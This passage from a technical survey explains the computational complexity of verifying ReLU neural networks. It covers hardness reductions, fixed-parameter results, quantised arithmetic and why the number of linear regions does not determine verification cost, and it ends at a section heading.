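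Without biases, multiplying a network's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So if the network has a positive output anywhere, it has one arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese and colleagues choose biases that move the origin to a point inside a given set P and add a constant t to the output. The new network's output exceeds t somewhere in P exactly if the old network's output is positive somewhere. Verification is therefore coNP-hard for every input set that contains an open set, however small or simple. One such set consists of all images that differ from a given image by at most a thousandth in each pixel.

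In these networks every neuron switches along a hyperplane through z, so every neighbourhood of z, however small, meets all the regions. But each of the typical inputs that Hanin and Rolnick sampled had a small enough neighbourhood that lay in only one region.

The gap between v/2 and v/2 − 1 in Sälzer and Lange's network already settles the case of one hidden layer and one output for the unit cube, although Froese and colleagues describe that case as previously open. The 2024 theorem shows that the input set does not matter. Its proof also allows a list of d − 1 neurons to replace the full on/off pattern as the certificate. Without biases, it is enough to look for a positive output along the rays where the neurons' hyperplanes intersect, and d − 1 hyperplanes determine such a ray up to its direction.

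### Few inputs or few layers

In all of these reductions, the number of inputs grows with the size of the formula or graph, so the reductions don't show whether verification is easy for a network with few inputs, such as a controller with five sensor readings. Froese and colleagues address this question in their 2025 paper on zonotope containment, which they extended in September 2026.

When d and L are fixed, verification takes polynomial time. The algorithm lists activation regions one hidden layer at a time, splitting each region along the next layer's hyperplanes and using LPs to discard pieces that are not full-dimensional. After L layers, it solves one LP for each region and each inequality of Q. The running time is n^{Ld} times a polynomial in the encoding size.

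This is polynomial only in a formal sense. For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, n^{Ld} is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. A fixed-parameter algorithm would remove d from the exponent of n, but Froese and colleagues prove that for every fixed L, positivity is W[L]-hard with respect to d, which makes such an algorithm very unlikely.

The classes W[1], W[2], ... lie between the fixed-parameter tractable problems and XP. Their defining problem asks whether a logical circuit outputs "true" for some assignment in which exactly k inputs are true. For W[t], the circuits have bounded depth, and no path from an input to the output passes through more than t gates with three or more incoming wires. The problem is in XP because an algorithm can try every choice of k inputs, but nobody knows a fixed-parameter algorithm for it. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would refute the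 Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Each additional hidden layer moves verification at least one level up this hierarchy.

The same network may be easy to analyse for one property and hard for another. Testing whether a single ReLU layer is injective, meaning it never maps two different inputs to the same output, is fixed-parameter tractable in d. But deciding whether a weighted sum of that layer's outputs is ever positive is W[1]-hard in d. Testing injectivity also becomes hard with two or more hidden layers, where deciding whether a network is not injective is W[L − 1]-hard.

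### The reduction from multicoloured clique

For a single hidden layer, the proof must keep the number of inputs small even when the graph is large. It uses the multicoloured clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, with an edge between every pair. Under ETH, no algorithm solves this problem in time g(k) · |V|^{o(k)} for any computable function g, where |V| is the number of nodes.

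The network has one input per colour, and the value of the input selects a node. Each node receives a positive integer, chosen so that no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 have this property. Suppose that the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2, the green nodes 4 and 8, and the blue nodes 13 and 21. The hidden layer then computes two kinds of functions:

- For each colour, a function of that colour's input has a spike of height 1 at each of the colour's node numbers. It is zero at distances of 1/8 or more from all of them.
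- For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of their two inputs has a spike of height 1 at u + v for every edge between nodes with the numbers u and v. It is zero at distances of 1/4 or more from all these sums.

Each spike takes three neurons, so the network has three neurons for every node and every edge. Its output is the sum of all the functions.

If edges join nodes 1, 8 and 13 to one another, the input (1, 8, 13) lies on three node spikes and on the edge spikes at 9, 14 and 21, and the output is 6. Without the edge between 8 and 13, the function for green and blue is zero at 21, and the output is 5. In general, the maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a clique exists, and at most k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 otherwise.

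The argument also holds for inputs between the node numbers. The output exceeds the smaller of the two values only if every function is positive. Each coordinate is then within 1/8 of a node number, so the sum of any two coordinates is within 1/4 of the sum of their node numbers. The sums of node numbers are all different integers, so the function for that pair of colours is positive only if the two nodes share an edge. Subtracting k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 from the output turns the question into whether the output can be positive, and one additional input allows the biases to be removed.

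A graph with a million nodes and five colours therefore yields a network with six inputs. The lower bound for cliques also applies here. Under ETH, no algorithm decides positivity in time g(d) · S^{o(d)}, where S is the encoding size, so for fixed L the exponent of the enumeration algorithm is essentially optimal. Approximating the maximum to within a constant factor is no easier than deciding whether it is positive, because any such estimate would reveal the sign.

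For two or more hidden layers, Froese and colleagues use logical formulas. The k inputs encode which k variables are true, the first hidden layer decodes them, and the later layers alternate between evaluating "and" and "or". Networks with more layers can evaluate formulas with more alternations, and these formulas belong to higher levels of the W hierarchy.

### One input and growing depth

If the depth may grow, even one input is enough for NP-hardness. Froese and colleagues pack all the names into a single number. With ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, the input 472 selects variables 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer contains a pair of neurons for each of the thresholds 100, 200, and so on up to 900. Each pair computes

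max(0, 2(x − a + 1/2)) − max(0, 2(x − a)),

which is 0 if x is at most a − 1/2, and 1 if x is at least the threshold a. At 472 four of these steps equal 1, and their sum is the first digit. The next layer receives 472 − 400 = 72 and extracts the second digit in the same way, and so on. The network that evaluates the formula follows after k such layers.

An input such as 99.8 falls on the slope of a step and gives a "digit" that is not an integer. This causes no false violations, because if the formula has no suitable assignment, the network that evaluates it never gives a positive output for any real inputs.

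A network with one input and one hidden layer has at most n + 1 pieces to check. The NP-hardness result therefore depends on the number of layers growing with the formula. Unless P = NP, this result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for fixed d when depth is unrestricted. When parameterized by L instead of d, the problem is W[t]-hard for every t, even with one input.

### Number formats

These theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Many deployed networks are also quantised, meaning that they use numbers with only a few bits, often eight. A specification that holds in exact arithmetic may fail after rounding, so verifying a quantised network is a separate problem. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard if the specification may refer to individual bits of the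 outputs. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it includes both NP and coNP.

The reduction starts from formulas that contain both "for all" and "there exists". The value of a "there exists" variable may depend on the "for all" variables before it. If there are k of these, the dependence can be written as a table with up to 2^k entries. The network receives the whole table as one number of 2^k bits, which is 1,048,576 bits for k = 20. The reduction remains polynomial because the network's description only has to include the width of this number, and writing down 2^k takes k + 1 binary digits.

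Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that, for networks that compute with fixed-precision numbers, deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, as it is for exact arithmetic. Membership in NP is easy to see for, say, 8-bit numbers, because an input is short and a checker can run the network on it exactly as the hardware would.

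Henzinger and colleagues attribute the additional difficulty to quantisation, because satisfiability for their specification language alone is in NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to that language, which is richer than linear inequalities, and stress that the PSPACE result is only a lower bound. But by their own theorem, the problem is only NP-complete at fixed precision even with the richer language, so the language alone doesn't explain the difficulty. The known proof of PSPACE-hardness also needs numbers exponentially longer than the description of their width, and 8-bit and 32-bit networks have no such numbers.

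### Families of networks and single networks

NP-hardness describes how running time grows over an infinite family of instances. A trained network with one specification is a single instance, whose answer is either "yes" or "no". A program that prints the correct answer takes constant time, even if nobody knows which program that is. So no individual network is "NP-hard to verify". The time needed to verify it depends on the verifier and the machine, and may differ greatly between verifiers.

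If the network is fixed and only the specification varies, the number of neurons is constant, so checking all on/off patterns takes polynomial time in the length of the specification. But for 300 neurons, the constant factor can be as large as 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 · 10⁹⁰. Knowing that the problem is polynomial is therefore as little help in predicting how long it takes to verify this network in practice as knowing that it is NP-hard.

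In the paper that introduced *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues claim that verification is computationally hard, but they also report using their verifier successfully on networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks were an order of magnitude larger than those earlier methods could analyse. This success is consistent with the hardness claim because a verifier can be fast on these networks and still take exponential time on networks that encode difficult formulas.

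Verification may also be easy for every network in a restricted family. Ferlez and Shoukry prove that two-level lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minima of explicitly stored affine functions, can be verified in time polynomial in the number of neurons for any fixed number of inputs. Restricting the network can also make it easier to compute the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. Computing it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. But if all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, Froese and colleagues can compute the version that measures a change by the sum of its absolute values over all inputs in polynomial time.

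Sälzer and Lange conclude from their theorems that useful families of networks with polynomial-time verification are unlikely, because practical networks easily meet the conditions under which verification is hard. This is persuasive for families defined by depth, number of connections or permitted weights. But training on data also restricts networks, and none of these theorems shows whether trained networks resemble those in the proofs, which have a narrow spike for every node of a graph.

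| What is fixed | What grows | Deciding whether a violation exists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Inputs, width and depth | NP-complete | Claimed in *Reluplex*, proof repaired by Sälzer and Lange |
| Number of hidden neurons | Inputs, specification, encoding size | Polynomial time | Sälzer and Lange |
| One hidden layer, one output, unit cube as input set | Inputs and width | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
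| Three values for weights and biases, six hidden layers | Inputs and width | NP-hard | Sälzer and Lange |
| One hidden layer, one output, any input set that contains an open set | Inputs and width | NP-hard; positivity without biases is NP-complete | Froese and colleagues, 2024 |
| d and L | Width | Polynomial time, with n^{Ld} as the main factor | Froese and colleagues, 2025 |
| L, with d as the parameter | Inputs and width | W[L]-hard | Froese and colleagues, 2025 |
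| One input | Width and depth | NP-hard, and W[t]-hard in L for every t | Froese and colleagues, 2025 |
| Precision of the network's numbers | Inputs, width and depth | NP-complete | Alsmann and colleagues |
| Specifications that refer to individual bits | Network and precision, with the bit width written in binary | PSPACE-hard | Henzinger and colleagues |

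## Why many regions do not make verification hard

None of the hardness proofs above counts regions. It is still tempting to explain the cost of verification by their number, with an argument like this:

1. A ReLU network of moderate size can have exponentially many regions.
2. A verifier has to examine every region.
3. So verifying a network of that size takes exponential time.

The folding networks prove the claim about size, at least for some choices of weights. The conclusion is also right about the worst case if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds, but that follows from the reductions from formulas and graphs. The claim that a verifier has to examine every region is false.

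The papers that mention both subjects word the connection carefully. Ferlez and Shoukry wrote "merely suggest", as quoted earlier, and Froese and colleagues call only "the naive approach" of enumerating all regions intractable.

The number of regions in the argument is a maximum over all weights, so a given network may have fewer. The examples below do not rely on this objection, since each of their networks has a huge number of regions, all of which intersect the input set.

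### Checking every region

The argument works for one method, enumeration. The algorithm of Froese and colleagues, outlined earlier, splits regions one layer at a time. For each region, it stores the inequalities that describe the region and the affine map from the input to the next layer's weighted sums before the ReLU. This map determines where that layer's neurons switch on or off within the region. For each piece that remains after the split, the algorithm sets the map's rows for neurons that are off to zero and multiplies by the next weight matrix to get the following layer's map.

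The algorithm can be tested on the two-layer network used earlier to compare the six definitions of a region. The first layer has neurons for x₁, x₂ and −x₂, so the regions after that layer are the four quadrants. In the upper right quadrant, the first neuron of the second layer receives x₂ − x₁, which changes sign along the diagonal, so the algorithm splits the quadrant there. The same neuron receives x₂ in the upper left quadrant, which is positive throughout, and a negative value throughout the two lower quadrants. The other neurons of the second layer cause no splits. The algorithm therefore finds the five full-dimensional activation regions counted earlier.

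The first k layers produce at most on the order of n^{kd} regions, so the last layer dominates the running time and gives the factor n^{Ld} mentioned earlier.

The regions can be listed without checking every on/off pattern, most of which never occur. A layer of fifty neurons on two inputs has 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁵, but at most 1,276 regions. Ferlez and Shoukry use a method by Avis and Fukuda that finds the patterns that do occur. For n neurons and a fixed number of inputs d, its running time is, up to a constant factor, n^{d+1} times the time needed to solve one linear program. This gives them a verifier for networks with one hidden layer that runs in time polynomial in the number of neurons and exponential in the number of inputs.

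Even this method examines every region only if the specification holds. Ferlez and Shoukry implemented a version for two-level lattice networks that stops at the first region with a violation, and ran it on random networks with two inputs. When they checked random limits on the output, running times varied because some runs stopped early. They also used the networks as controllers and checked whether these controllers keep the state of a random linear system inside a given polygon. That check has twice as many output constraints but was generally much faster. Every controller failed it, and the tool almost always found a violation early.

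### What the optimality result leaves open

If ETH holds, no method is much faster than enumeration on all networks, because for any fixed number of layers the exponent of the running time has to grow in proportion to d. The factor of proportionality is unknown, and Froese and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can run in n^{cd} time for some c below 1. This matters in practice because, for one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and six inputs, n^d is 10¹⁸, whereas n^{d/2} is 10⁹.

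When depth L and input dimension d both grow, the lower bounds for fixed L and for fixed d still permit an exponent proportional to L + d. For ten layers and ten inputs, L + d is 20, while the exponent Ld of enumeration is 100. Froese and colleagues rule out an exponent proportional to L + d with the construction that packs several names into one number. To encode 100 names, a network can have ten inputs that hold ten names each and about ten layers that unpack them. L + d is then about 20, but the underlying problem requires an exponent that grows in proportion to the number of names. In general, the exponent has to grow like (L + d)², which is at least as large as Ld.

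These lower bounds do not follow from the number of regions. For one hidden layer, the proof relies on the reduction from multicoloured clique, which does not use that number. A variation on that reduction gives a network with many regions for which the answer is still obvious. Suppose a graph has a million nodes, 200,000 in each of five colours, and no edges between green and blue nodes. The neurons for the nodes, three per node, are enough to cut the input space into 600,001⁵ regions, about 8 · 10²⁸. The network's output is a sum of 15 functions, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours, and none of them exceeds 1. The function for green and blue is zero everywhere because there are no edges to give it spikes. The output is therefore at most 14, which proves that the graph has no clique with all five colours.

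Similarly, in linear programming, a linear function on a d-dimensional cube reaches its maximum at one of 2^d corners, but we can find that corner in d steps by choosing the better end of each coordinate separately.

### A network built from a graph

The following family of networks shows that one question can be easy and another hard even when the regions are the same. The family is not from the literature, but it closely resembles the one Froese and colleagues used in 2024 to prove that positivity is NP-complete.

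Let G be a connected graph with nodes 1 to v. The network has one input per node, the input set is the cube [−1, 1]^v, and the output is

f(x) = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

summed over the edges of G. Two neurons per edge compute max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) and max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ). There is one hidden layer, there are no biases, and every weight is 0, 1 or −1.

The two neurons of an edge switch along the hyperplane xᵢ = xⱼ, so the activation regions correspond to the acyclic orientations of G, as explained earlier. All the hyperplanes pass through the origin, so every region meets the cube.

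No two activation regions have the same affine map, so the network has as many affine regions as activation regions. This follows from the earlier argument of Stargalla and colleagues about sums with one neuron per edge, which applies because |z| = 2·max(0, z) − z makes the output twice such a sum, minus a linear function.

**Lower bounds on the output.** The function f is convex, because it is a sum of convex functions. To check f ≥ c on any input set P given by linear inequalities, it is enough to introduce a variable tᵢⱼ for each edge and solve one LP:

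minimise Σ tᵢⱼ subject to tᵢⱼ ≥ xᵢ − xⱼ, tᵢⱼ ≥ xⱼ − xᵢ and x in P.

At the minimum, every tᵢⱼ equals |xᵢ − xⱼ|, since a larger value would increase the sum. The minimum over the whole cube is 0. If P instead fixes one input at 1 and another at −1, every threshold between −1 and 1 separates these two nodes. By the threshold argument used earlier for positivity, the minimum is then twice the smallest number of edges whose removal disconnects them. Finding this number is the minimum cut problem, which is solvable in polynomial time.

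Because f is convex, it reaches its maximum on the cube at a corner, where every input is 1 or −1. At a corner, each edge of G adds 2 to f if its ends have different signs and 0 otherwise. The maximum of f is therefore twice the maximum cut of G, which is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the nodes are split in two. Computing the maximum cut is NP-hard for general graphs, so checking an upper bound f ≤ c on the output is coNP-hard.

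Verifying a lower bound on the output takes a single LP, but verifying an upper bound is coNP-hard, even though the network and its regions are the same and the input set can be the same cube. The LP doesn't require counting the regions, which is #P-hard, as explained earlier.

| Graph | Nodes | Neurons | Regions | Maximum of f on the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Path | 31 | 60 | 2³⁰, about 1.07 · 10⁹ | 60 |
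| Complete graph | 31 | 930 | 31!, about 8.2 · 10³³ | 480 |

The maximum for the path is easy to find because each of its 30 edges contributes at most 2, and inputs that alternate between 1 and −1 make every edge contribute exactly 2.

In the complete graph, every pair of nodes has an edge. Each ordering of the 31 inputs is a region, so there are 31! regions. If *a* of the inputs are 1 and the others are −1, then *a*(31 − *a*) edges run between the two groups. This product is largest for groups of 15 and 16, where it is 240, so the maximum of *f* is 480.

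Any other graph on the same 31 nodes has fewer edges, so its network has fewer hyperplanes and fewer regions. So within this family, a short formula gives an upper bound for the network with the most regions for a given number of inputs. Networks built from graphs whose maximum cut is hard to find have fewer regions.

One might object that these shortcuts depend on recognising the graph, while a verifier works only with the weights. For the path, a general method is enough. Every neuron's argument z lies between −2 and 2, and on that range max(0, z) is at most (z + 2)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. The arguments of an edge's two neurons are z and −z, so their bounds add up to

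(z + 2)/2 + (−z + 2)/2 = 2.

Adding this up over 30 edges proves that the output is at most 60, without treating any region separately. For the triangle, the same method gives 6, although the true maximum is 4. Proving that the output never exceeds 5 therefore requires another step, such as splitting the problem into cases. No polynomial-time method can find the true maximum for every graph unless P = NP.

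Even when brute force is the only option, enumerating the regions may be a poor way to do it. For this family, it is enough to evaluate f at the corners of the cube. Since f(x) = f(−x), only half of them are needed, which makes 2^{v−1} evaluations. A connected graph has at least 2^{v−1} acyclic orientations, because the v − 1 edges of a spanning tree can be directed independently, so there are never more corners to check than regions. For the complete graph on 31 nodes, there are about 10⁹ corners to check and 8.2 · 10³³ regions.

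### A deep network with one input

The graph networks have many regions because they have many inputs, but depth can produce just as many with a single input. The 30-fold tent map described earlier has 2³⁰ pieces on [0, 1] and 60 hidden neurons, the same as the path network. A specification for it might require the output to stay between two given limits for every input in an interval [a, b].

The tent map T is continuous, so it maps an interval to an interval. Since T rises up to 1/2 and falls afterwards, its smallest value on [a, b] is at one of the ends. Its largest value is 1 if the interval contains 1/2, and otherwise it is also at one of the ends. A verifier can therefore compute the exact range of T on any interval from two evaluations, and repeat this for each further application of T. Starting from [0.1, 0.2], the ranges are

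[0.2, 0.4], [0.4, 0.8], [0.4, 1], [0, 1].

After three applications, for example, the possible outputs are exactly the numbers from 0.4 to 1. For the 30-fold map, 30 such steps are enough to decide whether the specification holds. On the whole interval from 0 to 1, enumeration would have to check about a billion pieces.

This works because only one number passes from each tent to the next, and an interval describes its possible values exactly. The one-input networks that Froese and colleagues use to prove NP-hardness carry several digits forward at once, so separate intervals for the digits would include combinations that no input produces.

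### Injectivity, equality and surjectivity

Some properties can provably be decided faster than an algorithm could list the regions. One is injectivity of a single layer, which the fixed-parameter algorithm of Froese and colleagues, mentioned earlier, decides. We can assume that the layer has no biases. In any region, the output determines only the product w·x for the weight vector w of each neuron that is on. The layer is injective exactly if, in every region, the weight vectors of the neurons that are on span all d dimensions.

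The algorithm searches for a region that fails the test by building up a set of neurons that must be on, instead of testing every region. Each stage has three possibilities.

- The weight vectors of the required neurons already span all d dimensions. Then no region in which these neurons are on can fail the test, and this branch of the search ends.
- Some input keeps the required neurons on and switches off all others whose weight vectors lie outside the required neurons' span. An LP finds such an input if there is one, and the layer is not injective.
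- There is no such input. Then wherever the required neurons are on, at least one neuron from outside their span is on too. Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets, implies that some d + 1 of these outside neurons are enough to guarantee this. The algorithm finds them in polynomial time and tries each one as the next required neuron.

Every required neuron adds a dimension to the span, so the search is at most d levels deep and has at most (d + 1)^d branches. Each branch takes polynomial time.

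A layer with the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) illustrates the search. No input makes all three arguments negative, so the algorithm first requires the neuron for (1, 0) to be on. The input (2, −1) then turns off the other two neurons. Near this input, the output depends only on x₁. For example, (2, −1) and (2, −1.5) both give (2, 0, 0).

Deciding injectivity is still coNP-complete. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do it in 2^{o(n+d)} time. But the fast-growing part of the running time depends on the number of inputs, not the number of regions.

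As mentioned earlier, the advantage disappears with more layers. To prove this, Froese and colleagues take a network f for which positivity is hard and build a new one that maps (x, t) to (x, h), where

h = t − 2·max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − f(x)).

If f(x) is at most 0, then h increases with t. If f(x) is positive, h decreases as t goes from 0 to f(x), so different values of t give the same h. The new network is therefore injective if and only if f is never positive.

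Deciding whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function takes only polynomial time, even if the number of inputs grows. Their difference is also a network with one hidden layer, and Stargalla and colleagues show how to test whether such a network is affine. They group the neurons that switch along the same hyperplane, so that each neuron's argument is a multiple cᵢ·g of one affine function g per group. If aᵢ is the neuron's output weight, the group's total output is affine exactly if the sum of aᵢcᵢ over the neurons with positive cᵢ equals the sum over those with negative cᵢ. The total output is then g times this common value. The two networks compute the same function exactly if every group's output is affine and these outputs and the output bias add up to zero.

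For example, x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) and x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁) both compute the larger of two inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are each written as a difference of two neurons, as in Bollig's network, the first expression minus the second has six neurons in three groups.

| Hyperplane | Contribution to the difference | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = x₂ | max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₁) | x₁ − x₂ |
| x₂ = 0 | max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) | x₂ |
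| x₁ = 0 | −max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) | −x₁ |

The remainders add up to zero, so the two networks are equal. A network with n neurons and at least n inputs can have 2ⁿ activation regions, but it has at most n groups. The method is fast because a first-layer neuron bends the output by the same amount along its whole hyperplane, so if the bends in a group cancel at one place, they cancel everywhere. With two hidden layers this is no longer true, and even testing whether a network computes the zero function is coNP-hard.

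The same grouping can be used to test whether a network with one hidden layer is convex. According to Froese and colleagues, it is enough to check that each group bends upwards. If they all do, one can replace each group with an affine function plus a single neuron with a nonnegative output weight. One LP can then verify any lower bound on the output, however many regions the network has, as in the graph example.

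Convexity also makes possible the polynomial-time algorithm mentioned earlier for the Lipschitz constant of networks whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative. This constant is the largest partial derivative, in absolute value, over all regions. Froese and colleagues describe the set of all gradients and their averages using additional variables and polynomially many inequalities. Two LPs per input then find the largest and smallest derivatives. In the path network, each neighbour of a node contributes 1 or −1 to the node's derivative, and no node has more than two neighbours. The constant is therefore 2, and 62 LPs are enough to compute it even though the network has a billion regions.

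Surjectivity, the property that a network's output takes every real value, is an even more extreme case. For one input and one output, Froese and colleagues decide it in polynomial time at any depth by deleting all biases, which does not change whether the network is surjective. The resulting function is a straight line on each side of zero, so it is surjective exactly when its values at 1 and −1 have opposite signs. Two evaluations are therefore enough even for a network with 2³⁰ pieces, because the bounded pieces between the two outermost ones do not affect surjectivity. With two inputs and growing depth, the same question is NP-hard.

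### The direction that holds

If the input set P meets only a few activation regions, verification is cheap. A verifier can process the neurons one at a time, as Hanin and Rolnick did to count regions, starting with P as the only region. For each neuron and each stored region, two LPs find the largest and the smallest value of the neuron's argument. If these have different signs, the verifier splits the region. Splitting never reduces the number of regions, so if P meets R activation regions in the end, the verifier never stores more than R. With N neurons and q inequalities in Q, it solves at most

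2RN + Rq

For a network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the worst-case factor n^{Ld} is about 10⁵¹. If P meets only 1,000 of the network's activation regions and Q has five inequalities, 605,000 linear programs are enough.

This bound uses the number of activation regions inside P. The number of affine regions cannot replace it, because the verifier may have to split a region even if the network computes the same affine function on both sides. Counting regions is hard, but R does not have to be known in advance. A verifier can start without it and stop once it has stored too many regions.

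It is harder to say which networks have few enough regions. Froese and colleagues think that guaranteeing this would require very specific assumptions about a network's structure, and that it is unclear whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. Small, sparse weights do not guarantee few regions. In their hard examples with one hidden layer, each neuron has a constant number of nonzero weights, all of moderate size. In the graph networks, each neuron has only two nonzero weights, 1 and −1, but the network for the complete graph on 31 nodes still has 31! regions.

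A lower bound on the number of regions does not imply a lower bound on verification time. This is true both for the maximum number of regions an architecture can attain and for the number a given network has inside P. For example, the path network has more than a billion regions in its input set, but a one-line proof shows that its output never exceeds 60.

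## Why a single affine region does not make verification easy

Verification is easy if the verifier already knows that the network has only one affine region. The network then computes a single affine map, which the verifier can recover by evaluating it at d + 1 suitable points, and any specification can be checked by solving one LP per inequality of Q. However, Stargalla and colleagues prove that determining whether a network has only one affine region is hard. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network that computes the zero function exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

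### The construction

Take a formula with v variables and m clauses. As before, the network has one input per variable, and its output is

f(x) = max(0, ε − Σᵢ δ(xᵢ) − Σ_C max(0, 1 − s_C(x))), with ε = 1/(v + 1).

The clause terms are the same as those in Sälzer and Lange's network. In the term for a clause C, s_C(x) is the sum of the values of the clause's parts. At a corner of the unit cube, this term is 0 if C is true and 1 if C is false.

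The sum of the δ(xᵢ) is a penalty for inputs that are not 0 or 1, since δ(x) is the distance from x to the nearer of these two numbers. Four neurons compute it:

−δ(x) = −max(0, −x) − max(0, x) + max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, 2x − 2).

Sälzer and Lange needed only |x − 1/2| because their input set was the unit cube. Here the function has to be zero on the whole space, and |x − 1/2| keeps growing outside the cube. The penalty avoids this growth because −δ falls on both sides of 0 and on both sides of 1.

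The offset ε makes the output equal ε at a satisfying corner. Without it, the expression inside the outer maximum would never exceed 0, and the output would be zero for every formula. The outer maximum replaces negative values with zero, so an unsatisfiable formula gives a function that is zero everywhere. This maximum is the only neuron in the second hidden layer, and the first hidden layer has 4v + m neurons.

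Stargalla and colleagues prove in two cases that the output is zero everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable. If some coordinate is at least ε away from both 0 and 1, the penalty alone cancels the offset. Otherwise, every coordinate is within ε of 0 or 1, and rounding them gives an assignment that makes some clause false. This clause has at most v parts, each of which contributes at most ε to s_C(x), so the clause's term is at least 1 − vε. With ε = 1/(v + 1), this bound equals ε, so the term cancels the offset.

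The earlier rounding argument for Sälzer and Lange's network gives a stronger bound by showing that the penalty and the false clause together subtract at least 1. The expression inside the outer maximum is therefore at most ε − 1, so any positive offset up to 1 would work here. The smaller offset also keeps the positive parts of the function in small boxes around the satisfying corners, which helps in the proofs about counting regions.

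### What the penalty prevents

Without the penalty, the network can be positive even if the formula is unsatisfiable. An example is

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂).

Each of the four assignments makes one clause false. But at (1/2, 1/2) every clause adds two halves, so s_C is 1 and no clause term subtracts anything. Without the penalty, the output there would be ε = 1/3, and it would be positive on a square of side 1/3 around that point. The penalty at the centre is 1, which lowers the expression inside the maximum to −2/3. (The formula that Stargalla and colleagues print lacks the clause "x₁ or not x₂", and the assignment x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 satisfies it. The value at the centre is the same with or without that clause.)

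### Two formulas worked by hand

The formula (not x₁) and (x₁ or x₂) has one satisfying assignment, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Here v = 2 and m = 2, so the network has ten neurons in the first hidden layer and ε = 1/3. The output is

f(x) = max(0, 1/3 − δ(x₁) − δ(x₂) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)).

| Corner | Term for "not x₁" | Term for "x₁ or x₂" | Inside the outer maximum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
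| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −2/3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −2/3 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −2/3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Around (0, 1) the graph is a hill of height 1/3. The lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 1 meet at this point and divide the hill into six flat faces. For example, the face where x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 1 is given by 1/3 − 2x₁ − (x₂ − 1). The six faces have different slopes, and the function is zero outside the hill, so it has seven affine regions.

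The network has many more activation regions. The penalty neurons switch at 0, 1/2 and 1 in each coordinate, which cuts the plane into 16 cells. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 cuts four of these in two. The second-layer neuron then splits each of the six cells that meet at (0, 1) into a part where it is on and a part where it is off, which brings the total to 26.

The formula x₁ and (not x₁) is unsatisfiable. It has one variable and two clauses, so the first layer has six neurons, ε is 1/2, and

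f(x) = max(0, 1/2 − δ(x) − max(0, 1 − x) − max(0, x)).

Between 0 and 1, the two clause terms are 1 − x and x, which add up to 1. Outside this interval, their sum is greater than 1. The expression inside the outer maximum is therefore at most −1/2 for every x, so the output is always zero. The network has one affine region but four activation regions, with borders at 0, 1/2 and 1.

### Consequences for complexity

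Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one affine region is NP-complete. The construction shows that the problem is NP-hard. It is in NP because two on/off patterns with different affine maps certify that the function is not affine, and linear programs can check that both patterns occur on full-dimensional sets. With one hidden layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by checking whether the bends cancel along each hyperplane, as described earlier.

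Wang (2022), in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, proved that deciding whether a network has more than K regions is NP-hard. Wang's network computes a minimum of v + 1 terms, for which the known constructions need a number of layers that grows with log v. Stargalla and colleagues strengthen this result with a proof that needs only two hidden layers, for any fixed K. Their proof adds K − 1 bends along x₁ = 2, x₁ = 3, …, x₁ = K, far enough from the cube not to touch any hill. The bends are so steep that none of the new affine maps equals one near a satisfying corner. Further hidden layers can pass the output on unchanged, so the problem remains NP-hard for any fixed number of hidden layers from two up.

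Stargalla and colleagues also mention a shorter proof for the case K = 1. It starts from the theorem of Froese and colleagues that positivity is NP-complete, in the version of their paper titled *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). If f is their graph network, max(0, f) is the zero function exactly when f is never positive. That network has no biases, so if its output is positive at some point, it is positive along the ray from the origin through that point. In the formula network, by contrast, all nonzero regions are bounded.

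The construction also applies to verification. Let P be the unit cube and let the specification be that the output never exceeds c. For c = 1/(v + 1), the specification always holds, because the penalty and the clause terms can only lower the offset. For any c from 0 up to but not including 1/(v + 1), it holds exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and in that case the function has only one affine region. Lowering c slightly therefore turns a specification with a one-line proof into one that is coNP-hard to verify.

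The network has only v inputs, so unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false, no algorithm can tell one affine region from several in 2^{o(v)} time. Stargalla and colleagues derive a similar bound in terms of the encoding size S. All weights are 0, ±1 or ±2, and the biases are short, so S grows no faster than v² + vm. An algorithm running in 2^{o(√S)} time would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^{o(v + m)} time, which ETH also rules out.

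### Comparing two networks

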